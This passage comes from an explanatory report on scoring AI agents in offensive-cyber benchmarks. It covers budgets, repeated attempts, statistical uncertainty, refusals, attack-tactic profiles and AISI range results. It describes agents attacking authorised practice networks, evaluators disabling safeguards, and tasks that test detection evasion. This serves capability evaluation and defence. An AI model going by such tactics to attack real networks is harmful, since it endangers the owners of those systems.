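| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 13.0 | 45 | 20.0 |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 10.9 | 75 | 17.8 |
| Kimi-2.6, Kimi Code | 9.0 | 49 | 18.2 |

On the ranges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 used about twice as many tokens as the other four models. Opus 4.7 used the most but scored less than half as high as GPT-5.5, so token use alone doesn't explain the ranking. But a 20-million-token limit would have stopped the average GPT-5.5 attempt about halfway through and let the average GLM-5.1 attempt finish.

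Steps differ so much because one step can be a single short command or a long script with pages of reasoning before it. The model normally rereads the whole conversation at every step, so a long output early in the attack is counted again each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 150) tokens over 150 steps, or about 11.3 million. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step processes twice as many.

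Tokens aren't an equal unit either, since their prices differ widely between models. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, therefore limited agents by money. They gave each model three attempts at each of 39 Cybench challenges, with at most $2.10 per attempt. GPT-5.5 averaged 21 tool calls per attempt and DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145, but their average costs were similar, at about $0.36 and $0.42. Most models made nearly all their solves within about 50 calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving challenges after more than 800. A limit of 50 calls would have favoured GPT-5.5, whereas a money limit lets DeepSeek v4 Flash use its cheap calls.

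The number of answers an agent may submit is also part of its budget. Kassianik and colleagues allowed three per attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows up to 999, but ends the attempt if three answers in a row are practically the same. An agent with 999 submissions can test many half-finished ideas by submitting them, while an agent with three has to check those ideas itself.

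### Success at different budgets

A score at a fixed budget is one point on a curve that shows how many tasks an agent solves at each budget. If two agents' curves cross, their ranking depends on the budget the organisers set.

Kassianik and colleagues calculate the whole curve from finished attempts. They add up the cost of the model's calls, in order, from the record of each attempt. For a cut-off of $0.80, for example, they count the challenge as solved only if the agent submitted the flag before its spending passed that amount.

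| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

The order is the same at both budgets, but GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8 falls from 36 points to 20. The budget matters even more when models have different limits. DeepSeek v4 Pro solved 43.9% with a limit of $0.75, which is 30 points below Opus 4.8 at $2.10 but only 12 points below Opus 4.8 at $0.80.

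Replaying finished attempts to compare two budgets removes much of the influence of chance, because both scores come from the same attempts. Separate runs at each budget can give odd results. When Kassianik and colleagues ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on a defensive benchmark with limits of $2.10 and $4.20, the run with the higher limit cost less in total.

The agents didn't know their budgets, so a real attempt with a limit of $0.80 should have gone much like the replay, apart from the usual randomness. An agent that knew its limit might have skipped a slow scan or submitted an answer earlier, so the replay may underestimate what such an agent can do for $0.80. The replay also can't show what would have happened after $2.10. Since the curve is in dollars, it shifts whenever a provider changes its prices.

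If an agent's success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, its score is only a lower limit on what it can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with Irregular in which agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step range, with less than 30 million tokens.

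A tight token budget can also hide how much better a new model is. AISI estimated the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For one recent model, that length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. Older models gained less from the larger budget, so the same limit lowers a newer model's score more.

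An agent that runs out of budget wouldn't necessarily have succeeded with more. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, tested two unnamed models for an international group of government institutes. One of them used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly changed its success rate. It often repeated a plan that had already failed. Evaluators can find out whether a larger budget would help only by raising the limit and checking whether the agent solves more tasks.

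AISI and Irregular also recommend reporting cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This figure usually falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as agents keep spending money on attempts that will fail anyway.

Kassianik and colleagues report $1.16 per solved challenge for GPT-5.5, but by this definition the figure is about $0.39. They appear to divide the cost of all three rounds by the number of challenges solved in an average round. Opus 4.8's total of $94.58 can't be the cost of one round, since 39 attempts at $2.10 cost at most $81.90. The error affects every model equally, so it doesn't change their ranking.

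The choice of budget cut-off changes the ranking. Kassianik and colleagues call DeepSeek v4 Flash the most cost-efficient model based on its result at a $0.80 cut-off, where it cost about $0.34 per success. At the $2.10 cut-off used for GPT-5.5, it cost about $0.48 per success.

### One attempt, the average of three, or any of three

Liu and colleagues report three success rates for each agent. The single-attempt rate is the share of tasks it solved in one attempt. The three-attempt average is the mean of the rates from three separate attempts. The any-of-three rate is the share of tasks it solved at least once in those attempts.

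On the web track without hints, GPT-5.5 found 19.1% of the 110 vulnerabilities in a single attempt, an average of 16.1% per attempt across three attempts, and 28.2%, or 31 vulnerabilities, at least once in three attempts. If every vulnerability were equally hard, with a 16.1% chance of success in each attempt, GPT-5.5 would find 1 − (1 − 0.161)³, or about 41%, at least once. That is 45 vulnerabilities, 14 more than it found.

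GPT-5.5 found 31 vulnerabilities at least once in three attempts, and Liu and colleagues report that it found 17 of them at least twice. Its average of 16.1% per attempt means 53 finds in total. Subtracting the 31 first finds and 17 second finds leaves five third finds, so GPT-5.5 found five vulnerabilities in every attempt and missed the other 26 at least once.

The table compares the actual results with two simple models. In the first, all vulnerabilities are equally hard. In the second, which is invented for illustration, GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance per attempt of finding each of 36 vulnerabilities and no chance of finding the other 74.

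| Attempts in which GPT-5.5 found the vulnerability | Actual number | All equally hard | 36 at 50%, 74 at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 65 | 78.5 |
| One | 14 | 37 | 13.5 |
| Two | 12 | 7 | 13.5 |
| Three | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The invented split fits almost perfectly, though other splits would also fit, and some of the 74 may be merely very hard. Equal difficulty clearly doesn't fit. GPT-5.5 kept finding the same vulnerabilities, so additional attempts helped less than the formula predicts. A fourth attempt should add about ten new vulnerabilities if all were equally hard, but only about two under the invented split.

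An agent's any-of-three rate, the share of vulnerabilities it finds in at least one of three attempts, can't be calculated from its average, and the two measures can rank agents differently. With the most detailed hints, GPT-5.5 averaged 33.0% on the web track and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 20.6%, but each found 48 of the 110 vulnerabilities in at least one attempt. Without hints, GLM-5.1 came third on single attempts, tied for fourth on the average and came fifth on any-of-three.

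The average success rate across runs is usually the best basis for a ranking, because it estimates the same thing as a single attempt but depends less on luck. The any-of-three rate, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three tries succeeds, is more useful for estimating what an attacker could achieve with several tries, but it is comparable only with other rates based on three tries.

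Seah and colleagues gave two models ten attempts at each task. On InterCode-CTF, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same with 39. A single attempt at each task would not have shown this inconsistency. The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. More attempts reduce the effect of luck on each task, but they can't make up for a small number of tasks.

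### How certain is a ranking from 41 hosts?

On the ranges without hints, GPT-5.5 had a single-attempt rate of 31.7% and Qwen-3.7-Max had 19.5%. These rates match 13 of 41 and 8 of 41. Liu and colleagues never give 41 as the total and list 43 hosts on the attack paths, so they probably didn't score two hosts or counted some differently.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the agent's true success rate in about 95% of studies. If the 41 hosts were independent tasks, Wilson's standard method would give intervals of 20–47% for GPT-5.5 and 10–34% for Qwen-3.7-Max. The interval for GPT-5.5's lead runs from about −6.5 to +31 percentage points, which includes zero, so this one attempt doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 is better. The three-attempt averages, 31.7% for GPT-5.5 and 13.0% for Qwen-3.7-Max, are stronger evidence that it is.

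Two agents can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap. On Cybench, Kassianik and colleagues calculated intervals of 87.2–99.2% for GPT-5.5 and 76.9–94.9% for DeepSeek v4 Flash. These overlap, but the interval for the difference between the agents' scores, 1.7 to 15.4 percentage points, excludes zero.

The gap between the two models' scores is more certain than either score because both models attempted the same challenges. If a random selection includes many easy challenges, both scores rise and the gap changes little. Kassianik and colleagues therefore repeatedly drew random sets of challenges from their results and recalculated the gap each time. They kept the three attempts at each challenge together, since three attempts at one challenge provide less information than one attempt at each of three challenges.

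A paired comparison like this requires the result for every task. Suppose Qwen-3.7-Max took over eight hosts and GPT-5.5 took over the same eight plus five more. If the agents were equally good, all five differences would favour the same agent only about 6% of the time. Now suppose the totals were still 13 and 8, but the agents had only three hosts in common. GPT-5.5 would have taken over ten hosts that Qwen-3.7-Max missed, and missed five that Qwen-3.7-Max took over. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time. A benchmark that publishes only totals leaves out the information readers need to tell these cases apart.

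Both calculations still treat the hosts as independent, which they aren't. An agent that can't get past the entry point of a range can't attack the hosts behind it, so one early mistake can make it miss five or six hosts. The true intervals are therefore probably wider than the ones above.

The safest approach is to treat each range as one task and compare the agents range by range. But AgentCyberRange has only eight ranges. In a simple count of which agent did better on each, one agent would have to win all eight to meet the usual 5% significance threshold, because equally good agents would produce a split of at least seven to one about 7% of the time. A comparison that also considers the size of each win could detect a difference with fewer wins, but the small number of ranges would still limit it.

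Repeated attempts at a single range leave a similar problem. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If both models had the same chance of completing it, nine successes would still split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. Results of 60 out of 100 and 30 out of 100 would settle which model is better on this range, but not on others.

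### Refusals

Some models refuse to attack even on an authorised practice network, so the organisers have to decide how to count refusals. A score that excludes them estimates how well the model attacks when it agrees to, while a score that counts them as failures estimates how well it works for someone using it as offered. Both scores are useful, but they can differ a lot.

Liu and colleagues excluded 12 range attempts in which Opus 4.7 refused. Its average score without hints was 15.0%, the second highest. They don't say how many of the 12 attempts were without hints. If the refusals were spread evenly over the three levels of information, counting them as failures would lower the score to about 12.5% and put Opus 4.7 third. If all 12 were without hints, they would make up half of its 24 attempts at that level, and the score would fall to about 7.5%, putting it fifth. These estimates assume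 that the refused attempts scored zero and were otherwise typical.

Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, but readers can also use their counts to calculate the results without doing so. The last column comes from later runs, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account.

| Model | Refused, of 117 | Success rate, refusals as failures | Success rate, refusals excluded | Later run |
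|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% (11 of 11) | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 99% (77 of 78) | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 87% (93 of 107) | 72.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 9.4%, close to the bottom of the ranking, if refusals count as failures, and 100%, tied for first, if they don't. Neither score is a good estimate of its ability, because the first mostly measures its safeguards and the second relies on 11 attempts that may have been unusually easy. Its later score of 87.2% is more informative, but verification can't be the only change between the runs, since Luna's score fell. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, so its score of 0% gives no information about its skill.

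Excluding refusals may also remove ordinary failures. Kassianik and colleagues identified refusals partly by searching for phrases of apology or inability, so an agent that gave up and wrote that it was unable to find the flag could count as having refused. All seven of GPT-5.5's failures count as refusals, so excluding them would give it a perfect score too.

Refusals also distort cost figures. Sol had the lowest cost per success in the study, mainly because refusing is cheap. Its 117 attempts cost $1.55 in total.

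Organisers must also decide whether to count technical faults as failures. Kassianik and colleagues counted six connection and software errors with MiniMax M3 as failures, since a user would have experienced them too. AISI reported GPT-6 Astra's result on its hardest range for completed runs only, so it is unclear how many runs were not completed and why. Organisers should publish the number of refusals and errors for each agent, so that readers can calculate the score with and without them.

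### The assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They estimated each model's overall cyber ability with a 95% interval (CAISI, 2026), using a method inspired by item response theory, which estimates model ability and task difficulty together. On their scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

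Kimi K3's interval is wider than the other models' because its estimate comes only from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, while the others' results cover more tasks and more kinds of attack. The wider interval fairly reflects the small number of tasks, but it can't fully account for their narrow range. All 41 concern exploits for V8, so the estimate wouldn't reflect an unusual strength or weakness in moving through networks.

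The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading US models is too large to be chance. Kimi K3 gained full control on none of the 41 flaws, while the US models gained it on 20 on average, or 49%. The 95% interval for Kimi K3's success rate reaches only about 9%.

Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), is less certain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 averaged 24.4%. A gap of eight points on 41 tasks would be weak evidence alone, but Kimi K3 also got further on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

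Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens. This shows that it can complete the range, but its success rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 2–40%. The two most reliable models completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts.

The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards to reduce refusals, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The assessment therefore compares the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get them to do. The ranking can reverse when safeguards are on. In the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Kimi K3 solved 86.3% of the challenges, while Claude Fable 5 refused every one.

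## How can the tactics of different agents be compared?

Two agents can get the same score by attacking in very different ways. One may study a network for an hour before attacking anything, while another attacks the first server it sees and explores the network only if that fails. The traces record this difference, but they can run to hundreds of steps, too many to compare by eye. Researchers therefore condense them into a behavioural profile, a short statistical description of what an agent did.

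### From a trace to a profile

The first step is to label every action, usually by attack phase, ATT&CK tactic or attack type. The table shows two invented traces of seven steps each.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| 2 | Reconnaissance | Exploitation |
| 3 | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| 4 | Reconnaissance | Exploitation |
| 5 | Exploitation | Reconnaissance |
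| 6 | Exploitation | Reconnaissance |
| 7 | Post-exploitation | Post-exploitation |

The simplest profile lists the share of steps an agent spends in each phase. Both agents spent 57% of their steps on reconnaissance, 29% on exploitation and 14% on post-exploitation, so this profile doesn't distinguish them.

Agents can be compared by the order of their tactics. Milner and colleagues, who built CTF-Abacus to trace where flags come from, calculate the share of an agent's phase changes that move forward. Agent A changes phase twice, both times forward, and scores 1, while Agent B changes phase five times, three of them forward, and scores 0.6. They classify a run as a steady climb if it scores at least 0.8, as a zigzag if it scores from 0.5 up to 0.8, and as making no net progress if it scores below 0.5.

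*ATLAS* (2026) keeps more of the order of an agent's steps. An AI model replaces each command and its result with a general category, and the software then learns a compact diagram of which categories follow which. This loses technical detail but makes recurring patterns visible, such as extra exploration before an agent gains higher privileges.

Profiles can also include persistence. If the first attack failed in both invented runs, agent A responded by attacking again immediately, while agent B went back to reconnaissance. Either response could be right, depending on why the attack failed.

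The usual measure of variety is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of actions with label i. Entropy is 0 if all actions have the same label and rises as the agent spreads its actions more evenly across labels. The formula 2^H gives the effective number of labels, which is easier to interpret. Both invented agents have an entropy of about 1.38, which is equivalent to dividing their steps evenly among 2.6 phases.

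### Where the labels can go wrong

Fixed rules are the most repeatable way to label actions. *CyBiasBench* (Lim, Ju and colleagues, 2026) uses 167 rules to sort web requests into ten families of attack, such as SQL injection. Three experts independently labelled 500 of the requests, and their average agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. This shows that the families are clear to experts, but the paper doesn't report how often the rules assign the right one.

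The comparison also depends on what is counted. A single command can start an automated tool that sends hundreds of requests, so if requests are counted, an agent that ran one such command could appear to have spent most of its session on that type of attack. CTF-Abacus avoids this by counting tool calls, but then a short request and a long script count the same.

An AI judge can consider the context of an action, which fixed rules mostly can't. But the boundaries between phases are unclear, since one script may both test for a weakness and exploit it. In about 11% of the runs that CTF-Abacus credited with an executed attack, no step was labelled as exploitation. Its definition allows this because attacks during vulnerability analysis may also count. If the judge separated these phases slightly differently, an agent's profile would change even though its behaviour was the same.

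Rare tactics can be harder to identify than common ones. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) tested a fine-tuned model that identifies ATT&CK tactics from incident descriptions and security logs. Its precision and recall were at least 0.85 for the most common tactics, such as reconnaissance, but it was less accurate for rarer ones, such as discovery.

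A judge that labels most steps correctly can still get the count of a rare tactic badly wrong. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 steps are post-exploitation, and the judge labels all 20 correctly but also gives that label to 3% of the other steps, it adds about 29 false cases. The judge has labelled 97% of the steps correctly, but its count of 49 post-exploitation steps is more than twice the true number.

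Using two judges helps reveal errors, but both can make the same mistake. Humans checked CTF-Abacus's verdicts on where flags came from. A separate audit, apparently by AI models, gave its phase and technique labels an average score of 98.3 out of 100, so the evidence that the labels are accurate is weaker than the score suggests.

Labels that explain an agent's behaviour are even less reliable. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar, of the security company ProjectDiscovery, tried to separate agents that lacked the skill for an attack from those that had it but didn't use it. Two ways of measuring this gave results that differed about fivefold. Koyalwar also notes that open-weight models show their actual reasoning, while the closed models in the study gave only a summary. A judge that reads the reasoning therefore has more evidence about some agents than others. CTF-Abacus avoids this imbalance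 by labelling phases from actions and results alone.

### How the agents behaved on AgentCyberRange

Liu and colleagues sorted the actions that all six agents took on AgentCyberRange's company networks into seven categories: reconnaissance, exploitation, finding credentials, pivoting (using one compromised machine to reach others), lateral movement, gaining privileges and evading antivirus software. Reconnaissance and exploitation made up the largest shares of every agent's actions. Finding credentials and pivoting made up a smaller but noticeable share.

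The agents differed in their tools. On the web track, GPT-5.5 relied heavily on short Python programs and was the only agent that visibly used specialised software to search for hidden pages. The others mostly sent individual requests. The search software may help explain GPT-5.5's lead, since many of the vulnerabilities were hard to find, but Liu and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.5 without it. Most agents divided their actions about equally between exploring and exploiting, while Qwen-3.7-Max spent more of them on exploiting.

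The traces also show weaknesses that you can't see from the shares alone. Agents overlooked stored credentials. For instance, they took over a company wiki but didn't systematically search it for passwords that would have opened the next system. They also wasted steps on decoys and repeatedly triggered honeypots, which are decoy systems that warn the defenders when someone touches them.

Some of this behaviour may come from the instructions. Liu and colleagues told the agents to keep moving, and said that reaching many machines usually scores better than gaining full control of one. The sample instructions don't ask the agents to stay unnoticed. An agent that hurried past a wiki or set off an alarm was therefore partly following its instructions. This can't explain differences between the agents, though, because they all had matching instructions.

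A single run is also a poor basis for profiling an agent's tactics. In one range, GPT-5.5 attacked the same service in two attempts. It used a ready-made attack in the first and failed, then wrote its own in the second and succeeded. Reading only one of these traces would give the wrong idea of how GPT-5.5 usually works.

### Does behaviour depend on the agent or the target?

In the CTF-Abacus study, 52% of steps were reconnaissance, 19% vulnerability analysis, 15% exploitation and less than 2% post-exploitation. Milner and colleagues then tested what determined whether a run climbed steadily, zigzagged or made no net progress. They used Cramér's V, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if one fully determines the other.

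Tactics were weakly linked to the model, at 0.08 or 0.10 depending on the judge. The link was about three times as strong for the type of challenge (0.26 or 0.27) and the benchmark (0.29 or 0.28). These values are still modest, so much of the variation must come from the individual challenge, chance or something else.

Lim and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They ran five agents on three vulnerable web applications and concluded that each agent concentrates on a narrow set of attack families, however it is prompted. The table shows the results from the 180 of their 630 sessions in which the agents were free to choose their attacks. The effective number of families is calculated from the published entropy.

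| Agent | Favourite family, share of all attack requests | Families tried per session | Effective number of families | Successful requests | Requests within a streak of three or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | Information disclosure, 25% | 7.8 | 6.1 | 32% | 23% |
| Kimi K2.5, Kimi CLI | SQL injection, 24% | 7.2 | 5.2 | 26% | 25% |
| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | Authentication bypass, 22% | 7.7 | 4.6 | 30% | 32% |
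| GPT-5.2 Codex, Codex | Information disclosure, 32% | 4.1 | 3.1 | 21% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini CLI | SQL injection, 23% | 3.1 | 2.2 | 32% | 26% |

The agents clearly differ. Lim and colleagues shuffled the agents' names 5,000 times among sessions with the same target and prompt, and the shuffled groups never differed as much as the real agents did. Claude Opus 4.5 tried almost eight of the ten families in a typical session, so "narrow" describes it poorly. The word suits Gemini 2.5 Pro better, since Gemini put two thirds of its requests in an average session into one family. But that family varied between sessions, and Gemini's most-used family overall accounts for only 23% of its requests.

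The claim about prompts is also weaker than it looks. Lim and colleagues used four prompts, which varied in whether they listed the attack families and whether they asked for a running log or a final summary. They compared the resulting mixes of attacks using Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 means two mixes are identical. The average was 0.038 across prompts and 0.054 across agents. However, the first figure is each prompt's divergence from the agent's own average, while the second is the divergence between pairs of agents, which naturally gives larger values.

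A rough conversion of the separate figures for the four prompts gives a gap of about 0.07 between pairs of prompts, slightly more than the gap between agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Codex account for most of the gap between prompts. For the other three agents, it is only 0.02 to 0.03, so their preferences seem stable.

In the other 450 sessions, Lim and colleagues told the agents to concentrate on a particular attack family. The share of attack requests that followed this instruction ranged from 24% for Gemini to 64% for Codex. It was higher for families the agents already favoured, which Lim and colleagues call "bias momentum". The targets could be partly responsible, because if an application has few openings for an attack family, an agent has little reason to choose that family and few ways to use it when told to.

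All five agents also had a lower average success rate in these sessions, by 1 to 14 percentage points. Sending agents to all ten families equally often would tend to lower the average, because three of the families had almost no successes even when the agents chose freely. The drop therefore isn't good evidence that steering made the agents worse attackers.

The two studies mostly measure different things. CTF-Abacus records how a run moves through the phases of an attack, while Lim and colleagues record which kinds of web attack an agent tries. Two agents can both move steadily from reconnaissance to exploitation while using completely different attacks. CTF-Abacus also sorts runs into only three patterns, which is too coarse to reveal many differences between models.

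The scaffolds may matter even more. All six models in the CTF-Abacus study used the same scaffold, so the comparison isolates the effect of the model. The five agents that Lim and colleagues tested each had a different scaffold, so any of their preferences could come from the scaffold rather than the model. Running the five models in one scaffold and labelling their attacks by family would show how much of the difference remains.

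The studies that can be compared all found that the target affects the mix of attacks more than the agent does. Lim and colleagues found that switching targets changed an agent's mix by 0.217 on average, about four times the difference between agents when all three targets were combined. That ratio is too high because combining the targets partly cancels out the differences between agents. On a single target, the agents differed by 0.094 on average, so switching targets still had more than twice the effect of switching agents.

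The difference between Koyalwar's results and AgentCyberRange's also fits this explanation. Koyalwar read 54 failed runs on small web targets. The agent failed to find the flaw in only one of them, and in 46 it attacked the right flaw but couldn't finish. But on AgentCyberRange's large applications, finding the vulnerable page was a major obstacle. A profile should therefore name the target as well as the model and scaffold.

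### What changes when an agent has several targets

Most benchmarks give an agent one target, so they can't show how it divides its effort among targets. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) placed 40 vulnerable web services in one environment without telling the agents what the services were or how to attack them. It ran six models in the same scaffold.

| Model | Targets explored | Flags submitted | Correct flags | Average rounds of interaction |
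|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 13 | 11 | 315 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 | 8 | 8 | 116 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 7 | 7 | 230 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | 8 | 7 | 40 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40 | 7 | 5 | 346 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29 | 7 | 5 | 114 |

Rani and colleagues see a trade-off between exploring widely and submitting only correct flags. Gemini 3 Pro fits this description, with the most correct flags but also two wrong ones. The other models fit it less well. DeepSeek V4 Pro came second with no wrong flags, while Qwen 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came last on both measures. Each model has only one set of results, so differences of two or three flags may be due to chance.

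Another useful measure is the share of explored targets that an agent solves. Rani and colleagues report 64.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it solved 11 of the 40 targets it explored, which is 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 7 of 31, or 22.6%, so Gemini still leads, but only by about five percentage points.

Giving up early can never raise an agent's score on a single target, but it can when there are several, because the agent can use the remaining steps on the others. For example, suppose an agent has 100 steps and ten targets, four of which it can break into with ten steps of work each. If it gives up on a target after ten steps, it can try all ten and break into four. If it gives up after 25, it has time for about five targets and breaks into about two. But if each successful attack took 15 steps, giving up after ten would mean breaking into none, while giving up after 25 would still mean breaking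 into about two.

CTFExplorer tests the decision to abandon a target better than it tests the choice of target. Its scaffold queues every service it discovers and sends a team of agents to each, a few services at a time. It also has a rule for abandoning a service that yields no significant findings. The model influences how long a team continues, but the scaffold largely determines which services get attention and when. To learn whether a model can pick promising targets, researchers would have to let it choose the order of attack.

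Two other challenges had services hidden behind the public ones. Every model got at least one of the five flags, but none got more than two. The models could usually get in but had trouble using that access to go further, much like the agents that overlooked the passwords in the wiki.

### Why a wider repertoire doesn't mean greater skill

Trying many kinds of attack may reflect versatility or a lack of direction. In the sessions where agents chose their attacks freely, Claude Opus 4.5 tried two and a half times as many attack families as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost the same share of the two agents' requests succeeded. Lim and colleagues also compared sessions by the same agent. More varied sessions were significantly more successful for only one of the five agents, GPT-5.2 Codex, which had the lowest overall success rate.

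Variety can still be useful. The success rate counts requests, so an agent that exploits the same flaw 50 times can score higher than one that finds five different flaws. A company that wants to find all its weaknesses would prefer the second agent.

In the CTF-Abacus study, agents used a median of nine techniques per run on Cybench and recovered the flag in 36% of runs. On InterCode-CTF, they used a median of 2.5 techniques and recovered the flag in 79% of runs. Milner and colleagues interpret the higher number of techniques on Cybench as a sign of thrashing. However, the comparison is between different benchmarks, and an agent has more reason to try other techniques when a challenge is hard. The comparison shows that the number of techniques is a poor measure of skill, but it does not show that trying more techniques lowers an agent's chance of success.

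A skilled attacker may need very few tactics. Koyalwar found that in most successful runs, the agent correctly guessed the exact flaw without first searching systematically. This was usually faster and cheaper than following a standard method. An agent that recognises a flaw immediately will have a short, narrow tactic profile, but so will one that knows only one attack and happens to meet the right target.

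Persistence, measured as the share of requests an agent makes during streaks of failure, is just as ambiguous. GLM-5.1 had the largest share, yet it used the fewest tokens per successful attack. GPT-5.2 Codex had the smallest share and the lowest success rate. Researchers could test versatility more directly by giving each agent targets that require different kinds of attack and counting the kinds it can carry out.

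### What profiles offer defenders

Defenders can use profiles to identify which agent is attacking them. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on the mix of attack families in each session, and it identified the right agent 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But its training data included other sessions on the same targets. It would probably be less accurate on an unfamiliar system, because the mix depends heavily on the target.

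*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) got better results with decoy services designed to draw out identifying behaviour. An agent has to state which model it uses and write short texts to obtain what looks like a valuable credential. The system uses the stated name if it seems valid and otherwise compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. It picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time. In a separate test, it identified which of four scaffolds an agent was using in 92% of runs, based on details such as the scaffold's time limit for commands.

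The 90% figure therefore depends partly on agents giving their real names. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to use false names, the names became unreliable, but the models' writing was still useful evidence. The comparison picks the closest known model, so it would mislabel a new model as a known one. It identifies the software but not the attacker, because many attackers may use the same model and scaffold.

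Even so, recognising the same agent in several attacks can help defenders link those attacks and test their systems against the software they face. Knowing an agent's weaknesses is also useful, but only for a while, because later agents may not share them. For example, a company would be unwise to leave passwords in its wiki just because current agents have missed them.

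## What do range scores say about defended and real networks?

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest range, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has strong security controls and no planned route to the target, unlike The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, which has weak defences and a planned route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built Zero Energy with the US security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login. They had to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research division, and AISI gave them no further guidance.

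GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its fastest run took about five hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*). The stopped run is why AISI refers to "every completed run". GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

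AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Each machine in the range ran software that automatically blocks suspicious activity, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well in the simulation. This may have made the range easier, since attackers often use stolen login details to move through a Windows network.

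A mistake in the router's settings also gave the agents more access than AISI intended. They could make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The results are therefore weaker evidence about initial access than about what the models can do once they can reach internal services. The mistake can't explain the whole result, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same access and still failed.

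### What a range can't rank once every run succeeds

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score at or near the maximum, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Zero Energy is already saturated for the two Astra models. They may still differ in reliability, because an agent with a 90% success rate would complete all 12 runs about 28% of the time.

The two models still differ in time and cost. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429. These figures are easy to compare because both models always succeeded, but they depend partly on what OpenAI charged and how fast its computers ran. They also show only that GPT-6.2 Astra is more efficient on this network, not whether it could break into a harder one that GPT-6 Astra couldn't.

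GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero doesn't show how close it came to succeeding. Partial credit could help, but a range without a planted route has no predefined list of steps to score, so the designers could give credit only for results that every route must produce.

The gap between two models also depends on how hard the test is. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 100% to 94% on Irregular's network attack tasks and by 100% to 0% on Zero Energy. Irregular's evasion tasks, which test whether an agent can avoid detection, matter most for defended networks, and GPT-6 Astra hardly improved on them, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%.

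Organisers can respond to saturation by building harder networks, but agents may soon saturate those too. AISI reported the first completion of The Last Ones in April 2026, and Zero Energy was completed within eight months. Organisers can also add an opponent. In July, AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added the software but still had no active defenders.

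### The same attacker with and without a defender

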